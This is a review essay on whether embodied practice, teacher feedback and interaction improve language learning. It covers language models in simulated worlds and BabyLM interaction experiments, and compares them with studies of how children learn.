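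The training data also differed. DRRN took 100,000 steps in each of eight copies of the world, while T5 trained on 211,092 examples from scripted solutions. Both received about a million parameter updates. The scripts always solved a task in a standard way, so T5 probably had few examples of how to recover from a mistake. The scores were also averaged differently, over the last tenth of evaluation episodes for DRRN and over all test versions of each task for T5.

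The large models made little use of what they had read, as two tasks in the experiment show. In one, the object to test for conductivity has a familiar name, such as "metal fork", so a model could rely on memory. In the other, the object is an invented "unknown substance B". T5 scored 0.05 on the first and 0.04 on the second, so it must have been failing for reasons other than not knowing the material, such as getting lost between rooms.

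Later systems beat these scores without practising in ScienceWorld. SwiftSage, a 2023 system, averaged about 85 out of 100 by combining GPT-4 with a small model trained to imitate recorded solutions. A newer test, *Unsatz* (2026), measures scientific discovery in 80 simulated worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of them, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven agents each solved 24 or fewer. These models were trained with extensive reinforcement learning as well as on text, so their success doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. But the 2022 result can no longer support the claim that a model needs its own practice to do simulated science. ScienceWorld also never tested language separately from the tasks.

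### A language model that learns by moving

Carta and colleagues made a closer comparison in BabyAI-Text, their text-based grid world. They had Flan-T5, a pretrained model with 780 million parameters, choose commands through the same token probabilities it uses to write text.

Suppose the agent could only "turn left" or "go forward". If the model gives the tokens of "turn left" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the command gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If it gives the tokens of "go forward" 0.3 and 0.9, that command gets 0.27. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.37, gives a 27% chance of turning left and a 73% chance of going forward. Reinforcement learning changes these token probabilities, so the training directly changes how the model uses words.

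On a mixture of tasks, the pretrained model succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps. A version whose only pretrained part was its word vectors was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. This supports training on text first, although the second version also chose commands differently.

An experiment on the effect of acting compared three copies of a language model. One trained online for 400,000 steps on a single task, going to a named object. The other two imitated 400,000 recorded steps, one from a model already trained on the task and the other from a scripted program that always succeeded. In the second test, invented words such as "faze dax" replaced the names and colours of objects.

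| How the model learned | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Its own play | 82% | 74% |
| Imitating a trained model | 69% | 70% |
| Imitating a perfect program | 73% | 63% |
| Choosing at random | 30% | – |

The model that acted did best in both tests, though with invented words its lead over the model that imitated a trained model was within the margin of error. All three models had the same number of steps, but with different content. A learner that plays for itself sees its early mistakes and learns from rewards, while these records came from agents that were already competent. The result therefore favours practice over imitation, but doesn't show that controlling the actions caused the difference.

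In other tests, Carta and colleagues found that the learning was narrow. They trained a model on five tasks and then changed the wording. When they replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell by 87%, to 12%. The model scored 1% without training in the grid, so a little of the learning had carried over. When they translated the simplest task into French, a language included in Flan-T5's pretraining, the trained model succeeded 2% of the time, far worse than random choice.

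If practice had mainly improved the model's grasp of what "go forward" means, replacing the phrase with a synonym should have hurt performance much less. Instead, the model seems to have learned which strings of words to produce in this grid. Carta and colleagues measured only success at tasks and left the effect on the model's other abilities to future work.

### Reading transcripts of a simulated house

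In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) checked how a model's general text prediction was affected. They used VirtualHome, a simulated household where characters can do things such as walk, pick up objects and open cupboards, but the language model did not itself act in the simulation.

Two kinds of program gathered the experience. A search procedure looked for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, such as putting a fork and a plate on the table. It earned 2 points for achieving part of the goal and lost 0.1 at every step, which discouraged pointless actions. Other agents wandered at random while the simulator tracked where every object went. The researchers turned the results into short texts with questions and correct answers, and trained the model to produce the answers.

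The four exercises were planning a chore, naming an activity from its steps, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object had passed through. In a counting question, Tom might put an apple on the table, turn on the television and put a cup on the table. The model then has to count the objects on the table.

Fine-tuning on such a narrow set can damage everything else a model knows. To limit this, Xiang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

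L = L_exercises + λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of parameter i before fine-tuning and θ_i is its current value. F_i estimates how important that parameter is for predicting ordinary text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a parameter therefore increases with its importance. They also restricted fine-tuning to a small set of added parameters.

The table gives results for GPT-J, a text-trained model with 6 billion parameters. The two tests marked bAbI come from an existing collection of simple reasoning puzzles.

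| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 30.41% | 67.01% |
| Listing an object's path (overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 33.86 | 98.67 |
| Choosing an object that is relevant to a chore | 77.78% | 85.44% |
| Choosing an object that is irrelevant to a chore | 35.19% | 39.51% |
| bAbI: listing what someone is holding | 34.74% | 84.99% |
| bAbI: finding an object by combining two facts | 40.48% | 26.08% |
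| Perplexity on varied general text (lower is better) | 3.443 | 3.537 |

On counting, correct answers rose from 59 to 130 out of 194. The gain depended on the protection, since an ordinary fine-tuned copy got only 32 right, fewer than before training. The rise in perplexity equals an increase of about 0.027 in average loss per token, so the model became very slightly worse at predicting text in general. Perplexity also rose in the three other models, by 1% to 7%. The household training therefore did not improve general language modelling, though it did little harm.

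Acting in simulated worlds improved parts of functional competence, especially keeping track of objects. But GPT-J's score fell 14 points on one tracking task, which required combining two facts to find an object.

Most of the improvement seems to depend on practising the same kind of question. When Xiang and colleagues left the path exercise out of a smaller model's training, its path score was 29.90, about where it had started, compared with 85.91 when they included it. Counting was an exception, since some of the ability carried over from the other exercises. The model scored 22.68% before training, 28.87% after all four exercises and 35.05% when they left out the counting exercise.

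The paper describes this as giving language models "embodied experiences", but GPT-J only read about them. It did not choose actions or respond to their results. Its counting performance still more than doubled, so it could gain this skill without controlling the actions. It needed many accurate accounts of small events that people rarely write down, such as each cup Tom moved.

The source of the actions still affects what the accounts contain. Random movement produces situations that sensible people avoid, and, like the coin toss in the heater example, it keeps hidden circumstances from determining which actions occur. But the simulator may have contributed little more than correct answers. A simple program could generate stories about Tom, rooms and cups without simulating a house. The study did not compare the simulator with such a program, nor did it give another model the same amount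 of ordinary text about housework.

### Own experience against other records

Liu and colleagues (2025), using text games, and Zhai and colleagues (2026), using a search task, also found that models that practised did better than models that imitated. Both comparisons have the same weakness as the BabyAI-Text comparison, because the models that practised also learned from rewards and failures, while the imitators only copied recorded behaviour. A model trained on another learner's successes and failures, with the rewards attached, might have done as well as the models that practised.

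The Qwen Team's results suggest the opposite, since their model became a better agent after a training stage in which it only predicted environments' recorded responses. A model can therefore learn some of what it would learn from practice by training on records of other agents, at least if it has already learned a great deal from text.

Samiei and colleagues' study of people matched the evidence most closely between the groups it compared, and participants who ran their own tests did better than those who watched the same tests. All of these experiments measured performance on exams, puzzles or tasks, and none used a grammar test.

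### What a clean test would require

In a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, which Zellers and colleagues cite, one kitten walked around while an apparatus carried another through the same movements. Both saw much the same things, but the carried kitten was worse at using its vision to guide its movements. The same design could separate the effect of acting from the effect of content in language models, if one model acted and another received the record.

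Two copies of a neural network that start with the same parameters and make the same updates on the same data in the same order end up identical, even if only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. For a network trained this way, control can matter only by changing which data it gets. A learner that chooses its actions can seek out what it does not yet know, so its data fits the gaps in its own knowledge. A passive model trained on the same data for comparison therefore has to start from different random values, so that the data is fitted to another model's gaps.

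Researchers could pretrain many small models, each from different random starting weights, on the same 100 million words, as in the BabyLM Challenge. They would then divide the models into four groups.

| Material for the second stage | Who chooses the actions | What a comparison with the row above would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own experience | The model | – |
| The record of a model in the first group | Another model | Control over the actions |
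| A record of random actions in the same world | A random program | Choosing actions with a purpose |
| More ordinary text | Nobody | What the simulated world adds as content |

All four groups should train on the same number of tokens and receive the same number of updates. Choosing actions also takes computing power, so the passive models should do the same calculations and discard the results. Otherwise the active group would use more computing power.

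The training method has to be the same too. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because it adjusts the probability of actions the learner chose, and a passive model learns from records of actions it might almost never have chosen. It would be simpler to train every model to predict the next text, including the observation that follows each action. The active models could choose the action whose result they are least certain about. This leaves out reward, which is an advantage in a first experiment because feedback is a separate ingredient. A later version could add the same rewards to the active models' experience and the passive models' records.

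Success in the simulated world should not count towards the main result. BLiMP and the invented-word tests would measure formal competence, while EWoK and the boxes test would measure functional competence, using objects and rooms that never appeared in the simulation. If the active models beat the passive ones on the boxes test but not on BLiMP, control would have improved the tracking of situations but not grammar. If the active and passive models did equally well, and better than the models that had read more ordinary text, the gain would be due to the content of the world.

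Each group would need many models because two training runs can differ by chance even when the method is the same. Luck on any one BLiMP item would hardly affect the score, since the test has so many items. Training this many models should be manageable. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J in 220 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and these models would be far smaller. The active group would take longer, though, because each model has to choose an action before it can read what happens next.

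## Whether conversation with a teacher improves language

A model that practises in a simulated room can learn what happens when it lifts a cup, but in most such rooms nobody talks to it. In other experiments, a small language model learns by conversing with a larger one through text alone. This lets researchers test the effect of feedback and a conversational partner without perception or physical action. These studies also usually include grammar tests such as BLiMP, which most studies of simulated worlds left out.

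### The student-teacher loop

The basic design comes from *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (ter Hoeve, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021). A teacher sends language to a student, and the student sends back a signal of how well it is doing. The aim is for the student to learn well from a small, fixed amount of material. Without that limit, the teacher could send everything and would not have to choose. The signal can be a single exam mark or a mark for each question. In a more ambitious version, the student tries out its own sentences and the teacher judges them.

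The first experiment used a made-up language with two alphabets, a to j and k to t. Every sentence was a random string of ten letters from one alphabet. The teacher could choose ten sentences from a stock of 100, with 50 in each alphabet, and it earned a higher reward when the student's perplexity on an exam was lower. The exam used only the first alphabet, and the teacher had to discover this from the student's marks.

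The students' results depended heavily on which sentences they were given. In the most favourable of five sets of runs, students averaged a perplexity of about 15 after ten sentences from the right alphabet, 161 after ten random ones and 48,000 after ten from the wrong alphabet. Because the letters are random, no student could reach a perplexity much below 10. The teacher learned to choose the right sentences by trial and error.

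A teacher can therefore learn what to teach from exam marks alone. But this student only reads and takes the exam, so another student would learn just as much from the same ten sentences in a file. The loop helped by selecting data and made no use of the student's own language.

### Trials and demonstrations

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, gave the student a more active role. The student continues a text as a trial, and a teacher that has trained for longer continues the same text as a demonstration. The student then receives a reward based on its estimated "age", meaning how many training steps its writing appears to reflect, as Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. Training alternates between these exchanges and ordinary next-token prediction.

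Students trained this way learned words faster than students that only predicted text, and both trials and demonstrations contributed. Separating the two is useful because a demonstration is just more text. If demonstrations had produced the whole gain, the students would not have needed to write anything.

Students also learned a word faster if they had used it more often in their trials. Ma and colleagues call this a practice effect, but the correlation doesn't show that practice caused the faster learning. A student may use a word often because the word is common in its training text, which would speed up learning anyway. The experiment measured how quickly students learned words, so it doesn't show whether a teacher helps with grammar.

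### The BabyLM interaction track

The BabyLM Challenge tested whether conversation with a teacher improves language in its 2025 Interaction track. The teacher could be one of three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, or any language model with fewer than 1 billion. Teams could fine-tune the teacher without limit. The student could read at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million. Four teams submitted ten models in total.

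Charpentier and colleagues supplied a baseline that learns from corrections. They divided the corpus into twenty parts and used one part in each round:

1. The student, a small network with the design of GPT-2, reads the first 256 tokens of a 512-token passage and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rewrites the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. If the continuation is incomprehensible, the teacher writes its own.
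3. The student trains on the passage with the teacher's continuation in place, by ordinary next-token prediction, for seven passes.
4. For two more passes, it trains to give the teacher's version a higher probability than its own.

The last step uses a method called SimPO. Let w be the average log-probability per token that the student gives the teacher's version, and l the same figure for its own version. The loss is

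−ln σ(β(w − l) − γ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The baseline sets β to 2 and γ to 1. A student usually starts by giving its own version the higher probability. If w is −3 and l is −2, the expression in brackets is −3 and the loss is about 3.05. If training changes w to −2.5 and l to −3.5, the expression becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Because of γ, the loss is still 1.31 when the two versions are equally probable, so the student has to prefer the teacher's version by a clear margin.

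The table compares the interactive models with baselines that learned from text alone.

| Model | How it learned | Language score | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO baseline | Text with a teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| BLM (the winner) | Text, then a teacher's marks for stories | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| CLASS-IT | Text, then examples of following instructions | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| Llamalogue | Family dialogue, then a teacher's marks for replies | 50.1 | 7.0 |
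| GPT-2 | Text | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT, version with the best language score | Text | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-BERT, version with the best human-likeness score | Text | 60.2 | 26.5 |

The baseline and the winner both use the GPT-2 architecture. Both scored about a point below plain GPT-2 on language and about three points above it on human-likeness. One text-only version of GPT-BERT beat them on both measures, so changing the network and the training objective raised scores more than adding a teacher did.

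In the comparison with GPT-2, the baseline's student reads Llama's continuation instead of the one in the corpus, so roughly half of its training text is machine-generated. Its score therefore reflects both the benefit of the corrections and the loss of the human writing they replaced. Under a fixed word limit, the comparison fairly tests which text is more useful for training, but it does not show that the corrections taught the student nothing.

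Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction is "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora". No entry in the interaction track outperformed the entries in the text-only Strict track. Choshen and colleagues give this as a second reason for ending the interaction track as a separate competition in 2026. They also removed toxic passages from the corpus because small models trained on it had produced hate speech when they talked with a teacher.

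### Marks for stories

The winning entry came from Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*. Their student first went through 90 million words of the corpus ten times. It then wrote 331,200 very short stories, all from the same fairy-tale opening. Llama marked each story from 0 to 3 on readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning made stories with higher rewards more likely. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, the reward was

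(S/9 + 0.4 × L/100) / 1.4,

where S is the sum of the three marks and L is the length in tokens. The student's best story earned marks of 2, 3 and 3 with a length of 76, so its reward was (0.889 + 0.304) / 1.4, or 0.85. A story of the same length with no marks at all would still earn 0.22.

| Test | GPT-2 baseline | Winner before the stories | Winner after the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 74.9% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
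| EWoK (world knowledge) | 51.7% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Entity tracking (contents of boxes) | 31.5% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| Tasks with extra fine-tuning | 52.2% | 53.1% | 52.5% |
| Invented adjectives (correlation with people) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Invented verbs (correlation with people) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The student's grammar did not change. It already had its large advantage over GPT-2 on invented adjectives before it wrote any stories, so that advantage must come from differences in pretraining. This weakens the case for crediting the teacher with the winner's human-likeness score.

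Entity tracking improved by 2.8 percentage points, which Mayer Martins and colleagues attribute to having to track characters and objects in a coherent story. This is plausible, but they trained only one model for each amount of pretraining. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats the entity tracking test as a supplementary measure because its results appear noisier than those of other tests, and Charpentier and colleagues found that many text-only models score well on it early in training, then get worse, then improve again. A small rise is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of situations better.

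Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interaction were as effective as 410 million words of extra pretraining. A student pretrained on 90 million words averaged 2.3 marks out of 9 after the story training, more than a student that had 500 million words of pretraining but no story training. But the same Llama model supplied the rewards and the final marks, so the student may have learned what earns marks from Llama rather than how to tell a story. The best story by the most thoroughly pretrained student hardly has a plot and includes a description of itself as "a story that made a great deal of sense". Ratings by people would be a better test of storytelling.

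The saving also disappears if the student's own writing and computing time are counted. The student wrote about 20 million words to receive its 1 million words of input, and this stage took 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with the equivalent of eight hours for all of pretraining.

The form of the feedback may explain why grammar stayed the same. Each story gets three marks from 0 to 3, which allows 64 combinations, or at most 6 bits of information. The marks also don't show which words were wrong, whereas next-token prediction gives the correct token at every position in a text. Students improved least on readability, the criterion closest to grammar.

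### Learning to reply

Stories are monologues, so a model trained on them might not learn what conversation teaches. Padovani and colleagues trained a model called llamalogue on 10 million tokens of conversation between children and their caregivers. They tested it by pairing a caregiver's utterance with the child's real reply and with a reply taken from elsewhere in the recordings. Both replies were the same length and neither repeated the caregiver's words, so the model had to pick the one that made sense as an answer.

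They then tried several kinds of further training. In preference training, the model learned to favour a good reply over a random one. The good replies were written either by children or by Llama in the style of a child. In reinforcement learning, llamalogue wrote its own replies and received rewards under four schemes. Two compared its reply with Llama's, one by shared words and the other by meaning. The third used a score from a model called OLMo, and the fourth used the probability Llama assigned to the reply.

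| Further training | Choosing the real reply | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| Preference training, real replies | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| Preference training, Llama's replies | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, four reward schemes | 60.6–63.7% | 55.1–56.4% |

Only the children's real replies made a substantial difference, and these are passive data because llamalogue took no part in the conversations. When it wrote replies and got feedback on them, it became worse at recognising a sensible answer. But some of those training runs were unstable, and Padovani and colleagues did not search for the best settings, so better reinforcement learning might have helped.

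Llama's replies may have failed because they made the task too easy. The good reply came from Llama and the bad one from a child, so the model could distinguish them by style without using the caregiver's remark. Even the real replies improved the model only on the kind of question used in training. None of the preference training raised its grammar score, and the SimPO baseline, which was trained on a much broader corpus, scored 72.2% on BLiMP.

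Other designs have had similar results. Padovani and colleagues describe an experiment by Stöpler and colleagues (2025) in which a model summarises a passage and earns a reward if a listener can answer a question from the summary. This is closer to real communication because the listener has to understand the message to use it. The training changed how the model wrote its summaries but did not improve its scores on language tests. Zhao and colleagues (2023) used people's judgements of stories instead of a model's. The scores on tests without fine-tuning again did not improve, but the model became a better starting point for later fine-tuning.

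Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, worked on keeping a conversation going, which small models do badly. When asked what it liked to do in summer, one BabyLM entry repeated the question and then explained that the months are "hotter and colder". Salhan and colleagues took openings from recorded telephone conversations, had a student model reply, and had Llama write a better reply. Over five rounds, they trained the student to prefer Llama's reply.

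The best of these students scored 75.7% on BLiMP, compared with 70.5% for a model without a teacher, but the teacher may not have caused the gain. Students that went through the same preference training with a maximum passage length of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024 scored about 56%, so this technical setting affected the score far more than the teacher appeared to. Although their grammar scores were close to chance, the students with the longer limit had the highest entity-tracking scores in the study, at about 41%, which is another reason to distrust small gains on the entity-tracking test.

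Human judges rated the conversations of the two students with the shorter passage length as grammatical and cohesive, but not appropriate or coherent. They did not judge any student that had trained without a teacher, so the ratings can't show how much the teaching helped.

A human teacher would adjust to the learner, so Salhan and colleagues also tried a teacher whose language became harder from round to round, following the levels of the Common European Framework, a scale for foreign-language learners. The student's BLiMP score fell from 76.0% after the first round to 75.2% after the fifth. Going from hard to easy gave almost the same final score, 75.3%. Both teachers followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment tested the order of the lessons, not the effect of responding to a student's mistakes.

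### Rewards based on how caregivers respond

In 2026, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, replaced the teacher's marks with feedback closer to what a child receives. Parents rarely correct grammar outright, but their responses may still contain clues to whether a sentence was well formed. Liu and colleagues trained networks on recorded conversations to predict how a caregiver would react to a child's utterance. They then used those predictions as rewards for small models that had already learned from up to 10 million words of caregivers' speech.

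One reward, structural alignment, measures how far a caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern. If a child says "the dog runs", the pairs of neighbouring word types are article–noun and noun–verb. A caregiver who answers "the cat runs fast" repeats both and adds verb–adverb. The score is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of pairs in whichever utterance has more, here 2/3. Other rewards favour utterances that would bring few requests for clarification ("what?"), many acknowledgements ("okay"), a warm response, or a response with a similar meaning.

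None of these rewards reliably improved results on BLiMP or on a version of it limited to words found in speech to children. But some of them changed what the models wrote. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of utterances that an automatic classifier labeled grammatical.

| Reward | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
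| Caregiver reuses the sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Few requests for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Warm response | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Response with a similar meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

This is better evidence than the single runs in earlier studies, because Liu and colleagues repeated each condition with several random seeds and allowed for differences in sentence length. The negative results also make sense, because a caregiver who hears "he a lion" may well answer "yes, he's a lion". The two sentences are close in meaning, so the reward encourages the mistake. One model trained on that reward did produce "he a lion".

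The positive results are harder to interpret, because a model can write more grammatical sentences either by learning grammar or by keeping to patterns it already handles well. Models rewarded for structural alignment wrote many sentences like "he is a turtle" and "I am a monkey". Keeping to familiar patterns seems the more likely explanation, since the BLiMP scores did not rise. It also matches Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Liu and colleagues leave the question open, because a reward can only correct sentences the model writes, and BLiMP covers many constructions that small models rarely produce.

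They also showed that reinforcement learning can, in principle, raise these scores. Rewards from a network trained to recognise the grammatical sentences in the tests themselves improved the models' results. This amounts to teaching to the test, but it shows that the training method works when the reward carries the right information.

The students also needed to know a good deal of language before rewards could help. Liu and colleagues found consistent effects only with at least 1 million words of pretraining. In the story experiment, a student pretrained on 20 million words mostly learned to write longer stories that still earned almost no marks. Rewards began to help somewhere between 20 and 50 million words. This supports the third camp's view that text should come first.

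Something similar may hold for large models. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) pairs models as students and teachers on four kinds of task. How much a student improved over repeated attempts depended more on the student model than on the teacher model, and the students that did best on their first attempt did not always make the best use of feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) treats using feedback as a skill that developers can train by rewarding a student for reaching the right answer after a teacher comments on its failed attempts. Both papers measure success at tasks, so they provide little evidence about language itself.

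### A teacher that has only read about the world

Critics of text training object that in most of these experiments the teacher, such as Llama, also learned from text, so talking to it gives the student no contact with anything outside text. The teacher would be in the same position as the octopus in Bender and Koller's story, which learns language only from the messages it intercepts.

The objection is right about grounding, but a teacher can still pass on information from the far larger body of text it was trained on. The competition's rules count that text towards the student's limit only if a team gives the student access to the teacher's probabilities.

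The objection also fails to explain the main result. A teacher doesn't need contact with the world to know that "these casseroles disgusts Kayla" is ungrammatical, and Llama knows English grammar far better than any of these students. If lack of contact with the world were the problem, a text-trained teacher should have helped most with grammar. The feedback was probably too coarse, or concerned the wrong sentences. A different teacher with no more access to the world than Llama might do better on grammar, but the objection still stands for the meanings of words.

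### Language games in a shared scene

Beuls and Van Eecke describe two experiments that answer the objection, because the speaker and the listener perceive the same scene. Neither experiment uses a large language model.

In the first, a population of artificial agents begins without any words. Two of them observe the same few objects through sensors, which report properties such as colour and size as numbers. One agent, the speaker, chooses an object and says one word for it, inventing the word if necessary. The other, the listener, points to the object it thinks the word means, and the speaker then shows which one it meant. If the listener chose correctly, both agents strengthen the link between the word and the concept and adjust the concept to fit the object better. They weaken links that lead to failure.

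The need to tell objects apart shapes these concepts. If the scene contains one large red ball and two small red ones, an agent can identify the large ball with a word for "large" but not with a word for "red". Over many rounds with changing partners, the agents settle on a shared vocabulary and understand one another almost every time, although no agent can inspect another's concepts.

In the second experiment, a tutor asks a learner questions about pictures of simple shapes, such as "How many red cubes are there?" The learner starts with basic operations, including selecting objects by a property and counting them. When the learner can't answer, the tutor gives the answer, and the learner looks for a sequence of operations that would produce it, which is a version of what Beuls and Van Eecke call intention reading. The learner then compares questions such as "How many red cubes are there?"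 and "How many blue cubes are there?" and can form a construction with an open slot for the colour, like the child's "X gone". It eventually answers nearly all of the tutor's questions.

A single answer often fits several interpretations of a question. If a picture contains two red cubes and two spheres, "two" could be the answer to a question about either. More pictures quickly remove the ambiguity. Suppose a learner is considering 1,000 wrong interpretations, and each happens to give the right answer for one picture in four. After five pictures, only about one wrong interpretation will still fit all the answers. A shared scene can therefore reduce the number of sentences a learner needs, while a text-only learner has no scene to check an interpretation against.

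But the saving depends on how small the world is. The designers built in operations such as counting and colour selection, so the learner has to consider only combinations of them. The questions follow a limited set of templates about visible shapes, and the tutor always supplies a correct answer. A conversation about a broken promise has no such list of operations, and often no agreed answer. The number of questions this learner needed is not comparable with the 100 million words of a BabyLM student, which read film subtitles and encyclopaedia articles rather than learning to ask about cubes. BLiMP would not suit the learner either, because most of the benchmark's words and constructions never occur in the game.

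The second experiment also leaves the role of conversation uncertain. If the tutor's next question does not depend on the learner's last answer, a recording of the pictures, questions and answers would contain everything the learner needs. The benefit would then come from the shared scene, which could help a passive learner too. The agents in the first experiment could not have learned from a recording, because their language did not exist until they began to talk. A model learning English has many existing examples to learn from, because English speakers agreed long ago on what words like "red" mean.

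## Whether children need interaction to learn language

Beuls and Van Eecke modelled their language games on the way children learn. They think children need conversations in a shared situation because the situation gives them clues to what people mean. Much of the case for training environments depends on this comparison with children. But a child in conversation has a person who responds, a scene to perceive and a body to act with. Some children grow up without one of these, and experiments can remove others for a few minutes at a time.

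### How much language children hear

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear at most about a million words a month. Beuls and Van Eecke cite the resulting totals of 60 million words by the age of five and 200 million by twenty, or up to 400 million for someone who reads a lot. Where people talk less around children, the figure may be 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 250,000 for every word a five-year-old has heard by the higher estimate and 2.5 million by the lower one.

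Interaction is only one of three explanations Frank considers for the gap between children and language models. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and people, or brains that acquire it quickly. Children also see, touch and smell the things they hear about. Most children have all three advantages, so the size of the gap can't show how much each contributes. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers tend to give models complex problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support.

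A model may not need trillions of words to learn grammar. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the best models in the first BabyLM Challenge came within a few percentage points of people on tests of grammaticality. They had at most 100 million words of text, slightly more than an American child has heard by early adolescence. Unlike children, they could reread the same text many times. Still, the result suggests that large models need most of their extra text for things other than English grammar, such as facts and reasoning.

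The kind of language matters as well as the amount. Frank describes TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that a language model wrote with a restricted vocabulary. Small models trained on it are surprisingly competent. Adults also simplify their speech when they talk to young children, so some of the benefit of being spoken to may come from simpler sentences, which a passive learner could also learn from.

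### Live speakers and recordings

Between six and twelve months, infants become worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether five hours of Mandarin could reverse this decline in American infants from English-speaking homes. The infants were about nine months old and attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. In the live Mandarin sessions, a speaker read to them, played with toys, made eye contact and used their names. One comparison group had similar sessions in English, and two others got recordings of the same Mandarin speakers.

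The test measured whether infants turned their heads when a Mandarin consonant a little like "sh" changed to one a little like "ch". Guessing would score 50%.

| Sessions | Infants tested | Attention (1 to 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin on video | 15 | 2.8 | Not reliably different from live English |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | 1.5 | Not reliably different from live English |

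The live sessions brought American infants to about the level of infants raised in Taiwan. The recordings had no detectable effect, although they contained an average of 50,000 syllables, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions.

The infants paid less attention to the recordings than to the live speakers, which might explain the result. Video held their attention better than sound alone, though not as well as a live speaker, and they still learned nothing measurable from it. The groups were also small, and Kuhl and colleagues ran the live and recorded sessions as separate experiments, without randomly assigning infants to one or the other.

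Recordings can change infants' perception in other areas. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes infants who regained sensitivity to faces of another race after watching daily videos, and others who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms after hearing a CD at home.

Kuhl and colleagues compare the infants in their study to songbirds. Young zebra finches usually need contact with an adult bird to learn its song, but they can learn from a recording if they press a key to play it. Control over the recording can apparently substitute for contact with an adult.

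Researchers can test whether responses matter by giving one learner a responsive partner and showing another learner a recording of the same kind of exchange. Held and Hein used this design, called a yoked control, in their experiment with the walking and carried kittens. The carried kittens caught up after two days of moving freely in the light. The experiment concerns vision, so it is not evidence about language.

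*Blicking through video chats* (Roseberry, 2011) used such a control to study how toddlers learn verbs. The published version (Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff, 2014) reports on 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. An experimenter taught them four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. The experimenter was either in the room, on a video call, or in a recording of a video call with another child. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the test, in which the toddlers saw two clips side by side and heard "Where is meeping?" Those taught by video call learned as well as those taught in person and far better than those who watched the recording, so the screen itself did not explain why the recording group learned less.

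A larger experiment had a different result. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) taught the invented noun "modi" to 176 toddlers, half of them about 24 months old and half about 30 months. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a script. Both age groups learned from a responsive person in the room. The older group also learned from an unresponsive person in the room, but neither group learned from a person on a screen, even a responsive one.

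The tasks may explain the difference. In Troseth and colleagues' experiment, toddlers had to work out from the speaker's gaze that "modi" meant an object hidden in a bucket, and then pick out the real object. Responses from a person on a screen were not enough for them to learn the word, and the older toddlers could learn it from a person in the room who did not respond to them. In Roseberry's experiment, toddlers learned and were tested on video, after a warm-up in which the experimenter played with them.

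The need for interaction also depends on age. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found that, for older children, a recording made to seem responsive worked as well as a live reader. For infants, the timing of a response can affect the sounds they make. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with a vowel or a simple word. The infants adopted these sound patterns when the answers followed their babbling, but not when they heard recorded answers at the wrong moments.

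Experiments like these last minutes or hours. *Language learning with restricted input* (Sachs, Bard and Johnson, 1981) describes two hearing brothers whose deaf mother cared for them almost alone and neither spoke nor signed to them. The older boy, aged three years and nine months, had heard English on television and briefly at nursery school. His speech was behind for his age, and his sentences had an unusual structure. The younger boy, aged 20 months, did not speak. After specialists began working with them, the older boy's unusual sentence structure disappeared within five months. The younger boy then learned to speak normally, with his brother as a model.

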